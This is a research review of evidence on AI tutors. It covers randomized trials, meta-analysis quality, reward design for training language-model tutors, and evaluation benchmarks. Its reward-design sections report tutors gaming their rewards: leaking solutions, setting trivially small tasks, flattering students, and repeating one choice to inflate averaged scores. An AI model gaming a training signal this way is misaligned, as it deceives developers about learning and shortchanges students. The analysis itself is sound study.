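The most negative result comes from the University of Maryland. In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors either to add an AI assistant to their course websites or to teach as usual (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected. The 2,379 students could choose whether to use it. Jing Liu also led the Goblins study and released both studies in October 2026.

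Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Across all courses, including some that could only be compared with similar courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. Students with access also took part less on the course website, with discussion posts, assignments and quizzes down by 0.90 SD in the same-course comparison. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

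These effects are very large given how little students used the tool. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and around 40 percent of those used it for only one session. Bartanen would have expected an effect near zero, and considers the mismatch reason enough to doubt the findings.

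The size of the declines supports the objection. If the assistant affected only the 15 percent of students who opened it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD (0.37/0.15) to lower the average by 0.37 SD, and their participation would have had to fall by 6 SD. Neither is believable, so either the assistant also affected students who never opened it, or something else differed between the two groups of courses.

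An official assistant on the course website might lead students to think AI is acceptable and use ChatGPT for their assignments. Or instructors might answer fewer questions because they expect the assistant to answer them. But the instructors also set the quizzes and awarded the grades. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders, or a few who set fewer online assignments, could produce a difference unrelated to AI. A common exam for all sections, marked by someone else, would provide much better evidence than final grades, which usually include work that students can do with any chatbot.

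The trial is also weak evidence about tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor turned on a mode that guided students, and only two instructors ended the term with that mode on. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. If the loss is real, it came from making a question-answering assistant available, and Liu and colleagues accept that their results don't show what a more guided tutor would do.

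### Fifty-two causal studies

For the November review, Walker and colleagues searched 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 with strong causal evidence. Forty-two of these concern tools for students, but only five report studies in American schools, because most of the new studies used college students. The review covers papers up to June 2026, so it leaves out the Maryland trial.

The reviewers find that students tend to learn more when they use AI to explain material or guide their practice than when it produces the work for them. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it. Those with AI knew more about the topic immediately afterward and a week later. Students who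 had used AI mainly to draft the essay wrote better essays while they had it, but not when they later wrote one without it.

This distinction is useful, but it explains less than it seems to. Contractor and Reyes let students decide how to use the AI, and students who ask for explanations may differ in other ways from those who ask for a draft. Using AI to learn also doesn't reliably help. Walker and colleagues list several studies in which students with an AI tutor or hint assistant learned no more than students with ordinary materials or practice software, though in some of these, students enjoyed the AI more or found the work easier.

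The comparison group and the test seem to explain more of the disagreement between the main trials. Putting the results on one scale makes this easier to see. If a student has a 50 percent chance of getting a question right, the SD of the score on that question is 0.5, so a gain of 3 percentage points is about 0.06 SD. The NUMI and Eedi figures below are rough conversions of this kind.

| Trial | What the comparison students had | When and how students took the test | Difference with AI |
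|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | An active-learning class | Straight after one lesson | 0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| Eedi | Prepared hints | Next topic, first question | 0.2 SD |
| Eedi | A human tutor | Next topic, first question | 0.1 SD |
| NUMI, three in a row | The same program without AI | One question, a week later | 0.06 SD |
| Khanmigo | Usual remedial sessions, often with software | Standardized test | 0.06 SD a year |
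| Maryland | The same course without the assistant | Final grade | -0.37 SD |

NUMI and Khanmigo come closest to adding AI to practice that students would have done anyway, and both had effects of about 0.06 SD. The match is partly luck, since one effect is for a single class period and the other is for a year. But the advantage of older tutors also shrank when the comparison students got the same content or when the test was broad.

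Ordinary students can still make large gains. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools, where students who had two sessions a week with Rori, a mathematics tutor that works over WhatsApp, gained 0.36 SD more than others. Those sessions were additional teaching, so the result is relevant to a school that could offer Rori or nothing, but a school choosing between two practice programs should give more weight to the results from Tennessee.

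Results also depend on whether students use the tutor. At Harvard and on Eedi, the researchers or the platform started the session, so every student in it got some tutoring. With Khanmigo and the Maryland assistant, students mostly had to ask for help. But a session that starts automatically also gives the student more time on the material, and none of these trials shows how much of the benefit comes from the extra time.

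The trials are less useful for choosing a model, because the Turkish and Maryland experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which were well behind the best available by late 2026. A better model would make fewer mistakes and might hold students' attention for longer, but it would not help the students who never sent it a message.

### Averages that are too good

Pooled estimates are much higher than the results of most of these trials. In *Does generative AI help students learn a foreign language?*, the education blogger Pedro (2026) reports that a recent meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 48 controlled studies of generative AI in foreign-language learning and found an average effect of 0.76 SD. The studies averaged about 108 participants each, 5,196 in total. In research on older tutors, small studies also produced the largest effects. Chatbots may suit languages better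 than mathematics because talking to a chatbot is itself practice in the language, but Pedro warns that the quality of the studies leaves the average in doubt.

The problem extends well beyond one subject. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* on an audit of meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 had found a benefit, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than 39 independent results would be, because meta-analyses on the same topic draw on many of the same studies and can all repeat the same errors.

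In *Why This AI Meta-Analysis Tells Us Less Than It Seems* (2026), Pedro recalls planning to write about a meta-analysis from a top journal, then finding that many of the underlying studies, and even some of the journals that published them, were of doubtful quality. A journal later retracted a widely discussed meta-analysis of AI in education.

Better studies would not entirely solve this, because an average also depends on which scores it includes. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford review from March, found that AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but that results were mixed once they worked alone. A meta-analysis that combines both kinds of score will tend to show a benefit even if nobody has learned anything. The Turkish experiment, for example, produced two large gains in practice scores, but one loss and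 one result near zero in exam scores.

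## Can a tutor be trained to maximize learning?

Mixing practice scores with exam scores would do even more harm in training a tutor than in a meta-analysis, because the tutor would learn to raise whichever score is easier to raise. So a developer who wants a tutor to maximize learning has to define learning precisely and measure it often enough to train on.

### Teaching as a decision problem

Researchers often describe teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of making a series of decisions about something one can't observe directly. For a tutor, it has these parts:

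- The state, s, is the learner state, such as whether the student can distribute.
- An action, a, is something the tutor does, such as giving a hint, showing an example or setting a problem.
- An observation, o, is the student's response.
- The belief, b, is the probability the tutor assigns to each possible state, so it serves as the student model.
- The reward, r, is a number that scores the result.

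The tutor also needs two sets of probabilities: how likely each action is to change one state into another, and how likely each response is in each state. It uses them to update the belief after every action:

- new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all the states the student could have been in before, and ∝ means that the tutor rescales the results to add up to 1. Bayesian knowledge tracing is a small version of this with two states, although it applies the evidence before the learning step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward:

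- maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

A tutor's action can help by changing the learner state or by revealing it. For example, asking the student with the brackets to try x = 2 can reveal whether the error was only a slip. The best policy will sometimes include such questions if the reward comes from a test next week, but there is much less reason to ask them if it comes from the next answer.

In the earlier example, students answered correctly 95 percent of the time when the tutor supplied the missing 12 and 70 percent of the time when it asked about x = 2. Suppose that the next day, 40 percent of the students who were given the 12 can distribute on their own, compared with 55 percent of those who were asked about x = 2. If the reward is a weighted average of today's answer and tomorrow's, supplying the 12 still earns the higher reward unless tomorrow's answer gets more than 62.5 percent of the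 weight. Giving learning a small weight in the reward may therefore not change what the tutor does.

### Five candidate rewards

Each of the obvious rewards can rise without the student learning more:

| Reward | How it can rise without learning |
|---|---|
| Next answer correct | The tutor gives the answer away or asks something easier |
| Student approval | The tutor flatters the student, or explains so smoothly that the student overestimates what they understood |
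| Time on task | The tutor chats about other things or slows the student down |
| Estimated mastery | The tutor gives help that the student model doesn't account for |
| Delayed unassisted test | The tutor rehearses the test's own questions, or weak students drop out before the test |

The delayed test is the best of these, and its two problems are fairly easy to fix by using new questions and counting everyone who started. But its results arrive late and depend a lot on chance. If one way of replying raised the share of students who get a question right a week later from 50 to 52 percent, a trial would need about 10,000 students per version to detect this reliably, and training a language model involves comparing a very large number of replies. It's also hard to know which of the hundreds of replies before a test contributed to a good score.

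This is why researchers mostly train tutors on faster signals or on simulated students. Older systems had an easier task because they chose among a few prepared activities.

### Atkinson's German words

Richard Atkinson ran an early test of such a system in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (1972). Students learned 84 German words at a computer. It presented a word, the student typed an English translation, and the computer showed the correct translation. Groups of students differed in how the next word was chosen.

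In Atkinson's model, a word could be unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. Studying a word could move it into either learned state. Studying other words could then make the student forget a temporarily learned word, but not a permanently learned one. The computer chose the word most likely to become permanently learned if presented again. One version treated all words as equally difficult, while another estimated each word's difficulty separately.

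| How the next word was chosen | Rank in practice | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Highest | 38% |
| By the model, all words equally difficult | Second | 54% |
| By the student | Third | 58% |
| By the model, separate estimates for each word | Lowest | 79% |

The four methods' ranking on the delayed test was the reverse of their ranking during practice. The method with the best delayed-test scores spent little time on words that students already knew, so students made more errors during practice. A developer who chose among the four by practice scores would have picked the one with the worst delayed-test scores.

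The simpler version of the model did slightly worse than letting students choose for themselves, so most of the full model's success depended on accounting for which words were hard. Vocabulary is also unusually easy to model because students can learn most words in any order. In algebra, a student who can't use the distributive property will have trouble with much of what follows.

### Policies that win in simulation

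Atkinson's method was a forerunner of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its policy to get more reward. *Where's the Reward?*, a 2019 review by Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill, covered experiments that used reinforcement learning to choose or order teaching activities. It significantly outperformed the baseline in more than half of them. It worked best when researchers constrained it with theories from psychology, as Atkinson had, and was much less successful at ordering topics that depend on one another.

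More than half is a respectable record, but a random order is easier to beat than a sequence designed by a good teacher. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, also reviewed experiments on adaptive sequences and found that most either had a weak baseline or changed several things at once.

Researchers usually test a policy on simulated students before trying it on real ones. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill did this with a fractions tutor, and the simulation predicted that a new policy would clearly raise test scores. With real students, the policy did no better than the baseline.

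The simulation failed because it shared the policy's assumptions. If a model of the student is wrong, the policy will exploit the error, and the resulting policy will still score well in a simulation built on the same model. For example, standard knowledge tracing assumes that students never forget, so a simulation based on it would show no benefit from spreading practice over several weeks.

The three researchers recommend testing each policy on several simulated students that make different assumptions. A policy that does best with all of them is more likely to work than one that does best only with the model that produced it. But all the models can share an error, so these tests can help reject bad policies before a trial and can't replace the trial.

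### Instructions for language models

The simplest way to make a language model teach is to give it instructions for teaching. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, it said the mode ran on instructions, written with teachers and researchers, to encourage participation, avoid overloading the student, prompt reflection, foster curiosity and give useful feedback. Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's learning mode for Claude similarly use questions to lead students through a problem. These instructions don't act as a reward, and the model gets no signal about whether a student learned.

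Google went further with LearnLM by training the model to follow teaching instructions. According to its 2024 report, *LearnLM: Improving Gemini for Learning*, the team didn't want to commit to one definition of good teaching, so it attached instructions to the training conversations, such as a request not to reveal the answer. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) adds that the training used reinforcement learning from people's preferences between replies. A teacher can then choose the method, but the training rewards the model for following instructions whether or not they are good.

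In their trial in Taipei, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students to chatbots with different teaching instructions and found no meaningful differences in exam scores or engagement. This suggests that the finer points of teaching style matter less than developers might hope. The trial doesn't show whether telling a chatbot not to give direct answers helps, because all the versions included that rule.

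Developers can also turn such a list of instructions into a reward. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) trained a tutor using scores from a larger language model. The larger model read each conversation with a simulated student and gave one point for each of five qualities, such as managing cognitive load and stimulating curiosity. The score did not depend on whether the student could do anything new afterwards.

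### Predicting the student's next reply

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, tried to include the student's response in the reward. For each point in a set of mathematics dialogues, they collected replies from a human tutor and three language models, and scored each reply with this formula:

- score = λ × (predicted chance that the student responds correctly) + (1 - λ) × (rubric score)

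The prediction came from Scarlatos, Baker and Lan's dialogue version of knowledge tracing. GPT-4o produced the rubric score by judging the reply on criteria such as whether it was accurate, identified the error, gave a useful hint and withheld the answer. The researchers set λ at 0.5, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of replies to favour the higher-scoring one.

In one dialogue, a student confuses income with profit in a problem where Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o's reply worked out the cost and profit for half a dozen, then told the student to recalculate the total. The trained model asked only for half of $50. Both replies got full marks on the rubric, but the student's predicted chance of responding correctly was 59 percent after GPT-4o's reply and 84 percent after the trained model's. With the two measures weighted equally (λ = 0.5),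 the replies scored 0.80 and 0.92.

Across the test dialogues, the average predicted chance was 65 percent for the trained model, 49 percent for GPT-4o and 45 percent for the human tutors. The trained model's rubric scores were almost the same as GPT-4o's. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained model achieved its higher predicted chance mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks.

Smaller tasks may be what a struggling student needs, but they are also the simplest way to get a right answer without teaching anything, and the reward is the same either way. A student who halves 50 correctly may still not know why the cost matters. The rubric limits how far the tutor can simplify tasks, but it is used to score only the tutor's words, not the student's progress.

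The "students" in these dialogues were also GPT-3.5, so the model was learning to predict another language model's responses. Two university students ranked the replies by how likely they were to elicit a right answer, and on average they ranked the trained model's replies first. However, they hardly agreed on individual replies (the correlation between their rankings was 0.06). The researchers call the lack of real students their most important limitation.

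### A penalty for giving the answer away

Rewarding one response at a time discourages questions that pay off only later. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, therefore rewarded whole conversations. Their tutor, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, tried to help Llama 3.1 8B with problems that Llama usually got wrong. After each conversation, Llama attempted the same problem several times, and other language models judged whether the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful. The reward was:

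- r = r_sol + (r_ped - 1) × λ

Here r_sol is the share of Llama's attempts that were correct, and r_ped is 1 if all the judges accepted the conversation and 0 otherwise, so a rejection lowers the reward by λ. For each problem, the researchers ran eight conversations, and the training algorithm made the replies in the higher-reward ones more likely.

The penalty, λ, has to be larger than what the tutor gains by telling the student the answer. If telling leads to a right answer 95 percent of the time and hints do so 70 percent of the time, hints earn more reward when λ is above 0.25. On a harder problem where hints work only 30 percent of the time, λ must be above 0.65. With λ at 0.5, the best policy would give hints on the first problem and tell on the second. That might be sensible, since a stuck student sometimes needs to be told, but here the choice depends on a single number that the developer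 set for all students and problems.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 11 | 29% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36 | 90% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 31 | 25% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25 | 11% |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 25 | 18% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29 | 15% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21 | 5% |
| Trained on the judges' verdicts alone | 8 | 3% |
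| GPT-4o | 33 | 35% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4 | 1% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution away in nine out of ten conversations. A modest penalty prevented most of these leaks and reduced the rise in solve rate by only 5 points. However, the tutor with λ at 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with λ at 1, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of the pattern. When λ is 1 or more, giving the solution away should never earn more reward than an accepted conversation, so the remaining leaks presumably occurred because the judges missed them or training was incomplete.

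LearnLM almost never leaked the solution, but it hardly helped Llama. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may withhold too much. However, real students did well with LearnLM in the Eedi trial, although a human editor checked its messages. A tutor that scores low with Llama may therefore still help children.

The main limitation of r_sol is that it measures assisted performance. Llama answered the same problem with the entire conversation still in its context, including anything the tutor had told it. The researchers acknowledge that measuring learning properly would require a delayed test of transfer.

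### Hiding the tutor's words

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead of adjusting the penalty. After the conversation, the simulated student had to solve a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It could still see its own messages, but a placeholder replaced everything the tutor had written. The reward was based on how much of the possible improvement the student achieved:

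- gain = (solve rate after - solve rate before) / (1 - solve rate before)

A student who goes from 25 to 55 percent achieves 0.3 of a possible 0.75, or a gain of 0.4.

A tutor trained on the gain alone still gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations, even though the student could no longer look it up during the test. Its simulated student improved just as much as when the tutor was trained not to give solutions away. Giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't remove the habit. Macina and colleagues therefore gave a fixed penalty to any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false. The same penalty setting worked for models from 4 to 27 billion parameters, because giving away the solution no longer raised the rest of the reward.

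The new test doesn't entirely separate learning from copying. A human student may well learn from restating a tutor's explanation, but when the simulated student repeats one in its own message, it simply keeps a copy of the text to consult during the test.

Training also changed the tutors' behavior in ways that nobody had specified. They asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, but mostly stopped reducing their support and assigning independent work. This is a serious loss because experienced students learn more from solving problems than from further help. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so the tutors got no reward for preparing students to work alone on the next few.

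Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, addressed a different weakness, which is that a tutor trained with one simulated student gains little by adapting. They created seven types of student from the same small model. Six types each accepted only a particular kind of help, such as a comparison of two approaches or a reason for each step, while the seventh had no preference. If the tutor offered the wrong kind, the student rejected it with a scripted complaint. The tutor had to work out from these replies which kind of help the student would accept, and it was rewarded for the student's improvement on the problem.

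Students solved 36 percent of the problems alone, 49 percent with the untrained tutor and 69 percent with a tutor trained on four of the types. A tutor trained only with the student who had no preference reached 52 percent. Some of this difference must come from learning to satisfy the scripted rules. But the tutor trained on several types also did better with the student who had no preference (76 percent, compared with 63), so it seems to have learned something more general about helping. The rules blocked only messages that contained the final answer, so a tutor could still supply every earlier step, and the students took the test on the same problem with the accepted conversation still visible.

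### Rewards over whole dialogues

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which reply led to it. If a conversation has ten replies and ends well, the algorithms above largely give all ten the same credit, even if it ended well mainly because of one good question. Scoring each reply separately solves this problem but encourages the tutor to do whatever looks good immediately.

Xin Shi and colleagues seek a compromise in *Beyond Pedagogical Principles*, a 2026 paper on Socratic tutoring. As Adak and colleagues describe it, the method judges a reply partly by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go. If a tutor can either ask what the 3 multiplies or supply the 12, one could simulate ten conversations that continue from each reply and compare how they end. The question would then get credit for a benefit that appears three turns later, even if the student's immediate answer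 is wrong. This method better reflects learning over a whole dialogue, but it depends even more on the simulated student, which has to respond realistically several turns ahead.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* proposes a way for a tutor to plan further ahead without planning every word. The system reduces the conversation to a compact estimate of the student's state and learns which broad type of action to take next to help the student eventually solve the problem independently. The estimate and the learned choice of action play the same roles as the belief and policy in a POMDP.

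None of these simulated students can learn or forget in the ordinary sense, because training doesn't change them. Their "learning" consists of what they can do with the text of the conversation, so no amount of this training can measure retention. (Whether they respond to teaching as real students would is a separate problem.)

### Choosing problems in Taipei

The best evidence that such methods can help real students comes from a system that optimized the order of the problems without changing the chatbot. Chung and colleagues tested it in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, from January to June 2025. Every student had the same lectures and the same GPT-4o chatbot, which was told not to give direct answers. Half the students, chosen at random, practised on a fixed sequence of problems that went from easy to hard in each module. For the others, a program chose the difficulty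 of each problem.

Standard knowledge tracing wouldn't have worked well here. Students had to solve each problem before moving on, so everyone eventually got it right, but hardly anyone succeeded on the first attempt, and typing errors were often the reason. So the researchers had a language model read each student's successive versions of the code and count the serious attempts, ignoring changes in spelling or layout.

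The program used these counts to estimate how much effort a student needed, meaning the expected number of serious attempts at a standard problem. Part of this effort, c₁, disappears with practice, and the rest, c₂, remains. A third number, τ, is the student's learning speed. After a problem of difficulty d, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, the model assumes that:

- new effort = c₂ + (old effort - c₂) × e^(-τ(1.2 + d))

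Suppose that c₁ is 3 and c₂ is 1, so the student starts with an effort of 4, and that the program initially assigns equal probability to a slow learner (τ = 0.2) and a fast one (τ = 0.4). The model's formula predicts that the slow learner will need about 3.0 serious attempts at an easy first problem, and the fast one about 2.6. If the student succeeds at the first serious attempt, the probability that they are a fast learner rises only from 50 to 57 percent. Because one problem provides so little evidence, the program started each module with a prediction based on the student's earlier work, including the quality of their conversations with the chatbot.

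The planner was rewarded for matching the difficulty of each problem to the student, not for the exam score or even the estimated effort. A student with more than 60 percent of the removable effort left should get an easy problem, one with 40 to 60 percent a medium problem, one with 20 to 40 percent a hard problem, and one with less than 20 percent a very hard problem. The planner earned 1 point for a match and lost a quarter of a point for each level it was off. After two easy problems, the slow learner in the example has 62 percent left and should get another easy one, while the fast learner has 38 percent left and should get a hard one.

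Since the kind of student was unknown, the program tested its options in simulation. For each of the four difficulties, it simulated 50 possible futures of up to ten problems, drawing the student's characteristics from its current probability estimates each time. It chose the difficulty with the best average score, observed what the student did and ran the simulations again.

At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person, without digital devices, and outside graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. The researchers had excluded students who dropped out or appeared to have cheated, among others, but found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. Beginners gained 0.22 SD from the adaptive sequence, while students who already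 knew some Python gained almost nothing.

Chung and colleagues say the result equals six to nine months of extra schooling by some estimates. That is hard to take literally, since the course lasted only five months and the conversion applies yearly gains on tests of general skills to an exam on that one course. Chung told The Hechinger Report that it was "not a perfect estimate". The students had also volunteered for the course, which offered a certificate they could use in college applications, so reluctant students might respond differently.

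### What the extra practice time explains

Students in both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but those with the adaptive sequence spent longer on them. According to The Hechinger Report, they practised for about an hour per module, and the others for half an hour or less. Over ten modules, that is at least five extra hours.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the benefit came through this extra engagement. Students' practice time accounted for 0.185 SD, leaving a direct effect of -0.03, which could easily be due to chance. The number of attempts accounted for 0.149 SD and also left almost no direct effect. On these figures, the adaptive sequence worked because students persisted longer with each problem.

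This is plausible, but the experiment randomized the sequence, not the time students spent. A student who understands more may keep trying longer, so persistence may partly result from learning. The researchers found that a moderately strong hidden factor could remove the mediated effect.

Rewarding time on task directly would probably be a mistake, because a program could add five hours by setting tedious problems. In Taipei, the extra time came from problems that the planner had chosen to suit the student.

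It is less certain that matching problems to the student caused the gain, because the adaptive group also got harder problems on average. The researchers argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain, since it had no significant relationship with exam scores in their earlier pilot study. But that analysis included only 28 students. The estimated gain was 0.42 SD per level of difficulty, with a standard error of 0.36, so the analysis can't rule out a large effect.

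A further trial could settle this by giving each student in the comparison group the sequence of problems that the planner chose for another student. Both groups would then get equally hard problems in equally varied orders, but only the planner group's problems would be matched to the student receiving them.

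## How should an AI tutor be evaluated?

A trial like that takes a year or more, so developers mostly use quicker tests, such as having teachers or a second language model grade the tutor's replies, or having the tutor teach simulated students. These tests can expose a bad tutor early, but most can't show that anyone learned.

### Five levels of evidence

Adak and colleagues sorted their 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports:

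| Level | What the study measures | Studies that stop here | Studies that get at least this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether a component works or single replies are sound | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | Teaching quality | 49 | 76 |
| 3 | What learners do next, in the task or the conversation | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | How much real students learned | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | Whether the learning transferred or lasted | 1 | 1 |

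Ten of the 88 studies measured human learning, and one reached the top level. Adak and colleagues warn that these are not failure rates, because many of the studies tested a student model, a simulated student or a grading program without claiming that people had learned anything. Of the 34 studies that reported an outcome for the learner or the task, the same 10 measured human learning. The levels also rank claims, not the quality of the work, so a careful study at level 2 can be better than a careless one at level 4.

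Levels 3 and 5 are less demanding than they sound. Level 3 includes the experiment with penalties for giving the answer away, which used Llama as its only student. The only level 5 study, the NUMI experiment, tested students about a week after one class period. By this count, none of the 88 studies tested what students remembered months after the tutoring ended.

A test at level 1 can rule a tutor out. If the tutor marks x = 1 as wrong for 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16, it isn't ready for students. But a tutor that marks every line correctly may still teach badly, so most researchers also grade the teaching.

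### Grading the replies

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) proposed eight criteria for judging replies to a student's mistake and introduced the MRBench benchmark. MRBench contains 192 dialogues and 1,596 replies from human tutors and language models, according to *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026). People labelled each reply for whether it identified the mistake, located it, revealed the answer, offered guidance and made the next step clear, and for its coherence, tone and human-likeness.

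If a tutor tells the student who wrote 6x + 4 - 2 = 16 that 3 times 4 is 12, the reply scores well on identifying and locating the mistake and badly for revealing the answer. Those scores describe the reply accurately, but the criteria are the same for every student, even one who has been stuck on the line for ten minutes.

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which more than 50 teams entered programs to apply four of the criteria, answering "yes", "to some extent" or "no". The organizers scored the programs by macro F1, which gives the three answers equal weight, however rare. A program that always answered "yes" to whether the tutor had identified the mistake would be right 74 percent of the time but have a macro F1 of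 only 28 out of 100. The best programs scored 72 on identifying the mistake, 60 on locating it and 58 on guidance. People also disagreed about some replies, with agreement of about 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Newer benchmarks use more detailed checklists. Scale Labs' *TutorBench* has 1,490 examples from six science and mathematics subjects, and more than half include images, such as a student's handwritten work. Expert tutors wrote 3 to 39 criteria for each example. A response earns 5 points for a highly desirable feature and loses 5 for a critical failure, such as giving the answer to a student who wanted only a hint. Muse Spark leads the public ranking with 68.6 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 55.7. GPT-4o is last with 36.1. The ranking doesn't yet include the newest models.

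Scale Labs kept only the examples on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50 percent, so the benchmark overstates how often a model fails on ordinary questions. GPT-5.4 Pro's result therefore doesn't mean that it tutors badly almost half the time. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models than to judging whether one is good enough.

*TutorCaseBench* (2026) turns published case studies into 923 dialogues with students who have learning and behavioural difficulties, whom most benchmarks leave out. When the models had to write a reply, the best of the 11 satisfied a criterion in only 55.8 percent of cases. The models did better at picking a suitable strategy from a list, so a tutor may be able to choose the right general approach and still fail to put it into words for a particular student.

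Most of these tests grade one reply at a time. *SafeTutors* (2026), which tests safety and teaching together in mathematics, physics and chemistry, uses whole conversations because some failures appear only over several turns. For example, a single hint may be fine, but a student who gets ten in a row may have done nothing except copy.

### AI judges and human judges

TutorBench uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to apply its criteria. On 250 examples that people also graded, the model's agreement with people was 0.78, while people's agreement with each other was 0.75. An AI judge therefore seems about as good as another person at applying checklists this specific.

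AI judges agree less with human raters when the criteria are vaguer. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model and eight people with mathematics tutoring experience rated the same replies. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.71 for overall quality and 0.79 for how caring the reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was. An AI judge could therefore seem reliable overall but be much less reliable on usefulness, the quality that matters most for learning.

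*ExplainRoute* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 between ratings by a language model and ratings by three teaching assistants from a Java course. They disagreed most about a version of the tutor that had no information about the learner's state, which the assistants rated 3.92 on average and the model rated 2.82. The assistants may have missed the omission, or the model may have penalized it even though it made little difference to the replies. More ratings wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both the assistants and the model judged the text without seeing what a student did with it.

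### Changing the student and keeping the question

Whether a tutor uses what it knows about a student is easier to test. The researcher keeps the problem and the student's latest line fixed, changes the student's history, and checks whether the tutor's action changes in a suitable way. For the line 6x + 4 - 2 = 16, three cases might be:

| What the tutor knows about the student | Suitable action |
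|---|---|
| Distributed correctly in the last eight problems, without help | Ask the student to check the line |
| Has never distributed correctly | Explain the rule or show an example |
| Same record as the first student, but a different name | Same action as for the first student |

Language models vary from one run to the next, so the researcher should run each case repeatedly. If the tutor asks the student to check the line in 18 of 20 runs for the first student and 4 of 20 for the second, it is using the record. If the counts are 12 and 11, it probably isn't. The researcher should count actions, not just measure how much the wording changes as Borchers and Shou did. The actions must also suit each student, because a tutor that lectured the first student and quizzed the second would be responding to the learner state but choosing the wrong action for both.

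Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) does something similar with real lessons. Experienced teachers read 462 transcripts of one-to-one mathematics tutoring in grades 2 to 7 and marked more than 1,500 moments when the tutor had to choose between giving support and pushing the student to think harder. One of seven language models then took over from the tutor at such a moment and taught a simulated student for five turns. The models tended to help too much when their prompt contained little more than an instruction to tutor well, but all seven improved when the prompt described the choice.

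Human tutors in the transcripts gave suitable support in 46 percent of the moments that called for it, and pushed for harder thinking in 18 percent of the moments that called for that. With the fuller prompt, every model did better on both measures. Ai2 doesn't claim that the models are better tutors, because the teachers had looked for moments when the human tutoring could have gone better.

An average score for adaptivity can't replace such a test. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz had Gemini 3.1 Pro plan five activities for each of 2,000 invented learners. They scored every choice, such as how much support to give, from -1 to 1 for how well it suited the learner. Then they trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make the highest-scoring choices. On the 30 cases where Gemini had done worst, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But 31 trained educators, who didn't know which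 plans had changed, rated the new plans 3.03 out of 5 and the old ones 4.46.

The trained model had learned to pick one option for each kind of decision and repeat it in all five activities. This is the best way to raise an average of separately scored choices, but it makes the lesson monotonous. For the type of cognitive task, the model gave the same option to all 200 learners in a new set. Its score on that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but its overall score rose because the other decisions improved. If the researchers had changed only the learner and compared the choices, they would have seen immediately that the model had stopped adapting the task type to the learner.

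The ratings may have fallen partly because the new plans were worded in stock phrases that hardly mentioned the learner. The educators' ratings of the original plans were also a weak standard, since 90% of them were 4 or 5, and the plans with the lowest and highest adaptivity scores got almost the same average rating.

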